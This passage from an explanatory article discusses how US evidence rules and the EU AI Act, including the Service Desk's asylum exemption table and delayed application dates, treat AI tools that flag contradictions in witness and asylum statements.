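The standard should be higher if someone offers the tool's verdict as evidence in court. In December 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered how a party could rely on machine-learning output that nobody can fully explain. It suggested showing how the machine was trained and establishing, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. Few sellers of contradiction checkers have published anything that would meet this test. In most cases a lawyer can avoid having to meet it by using the tool only to find passages that may conflict, then presenting those passages instead of the verdict.

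### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its high-risk category includes certain systems that police and asylum authorities use, such as those that help evaluate the reliability of evidence. Developers of high-risk systems will have to meet standards for training and testing data and write technical documentation that shows how their systems comply.

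The AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission runs to help people apply the law, gives an example much like a contradiction checker: a system that helps police assess a witness's credibility by analysing whether her statements are consistent with each other and with verified facts. A tool that compared the cleaner's statements with the door log would probably be high-risk if the police used it for that purpose. A lawyer's own tool falls outside these two categories, which cover systems used by or on behalf of public authorities.

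For asylum, the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* draws a finer line:

| What the system does | How the examples treat it |
|---|---|
| Identifies substantive or credibility-relevant discrepancies with earlier submissions | High-risk |
| Highlights word-for-word differences, with no credibility assessment or suggested questions | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
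| Judges how significant those differences are, or labels them as credibility concerns | No longer exempt |
| Writes a neutral summary of an interview | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Adds something to the summary that the applicant did not say | No longer exempt |

This gives developers an incentive to make reports less useful. The better report on the cleaner explains under what conditions the passages would conflict and suggests a question to ask her, so a similar report in an asylum case would lose the exemption. A developer could keep the exemption by removing the explanation and the question and highlighting every changed word instead. The official would then see "about nine" and "nine or so" marked in the same way as "nobody" and "the guard", with no help in telling a harmless difference from a serious one.

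The exemption still makes some sense, because a tool that only highlights words can't present a false contradiction as a finding. But an official may treat each highlighted difference as evidence against the applicant, much as the immigration judge did with Serra's list of countries. Developers who want to help officials interpret differences should accept the high-risk rules, since any tool that influences asylum decisions ought to have good test data and proper documentation anyway.

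These examples don't settle the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

As of December 2026, the high-risk rules don't yet apply to any of these tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk uses in policing and asylum. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards developers need are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering how companies manage quality.

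A system already in use on 2 December 2027 generally has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that starts using a contradiction checker in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply, as long as nobody significantly changes the design.
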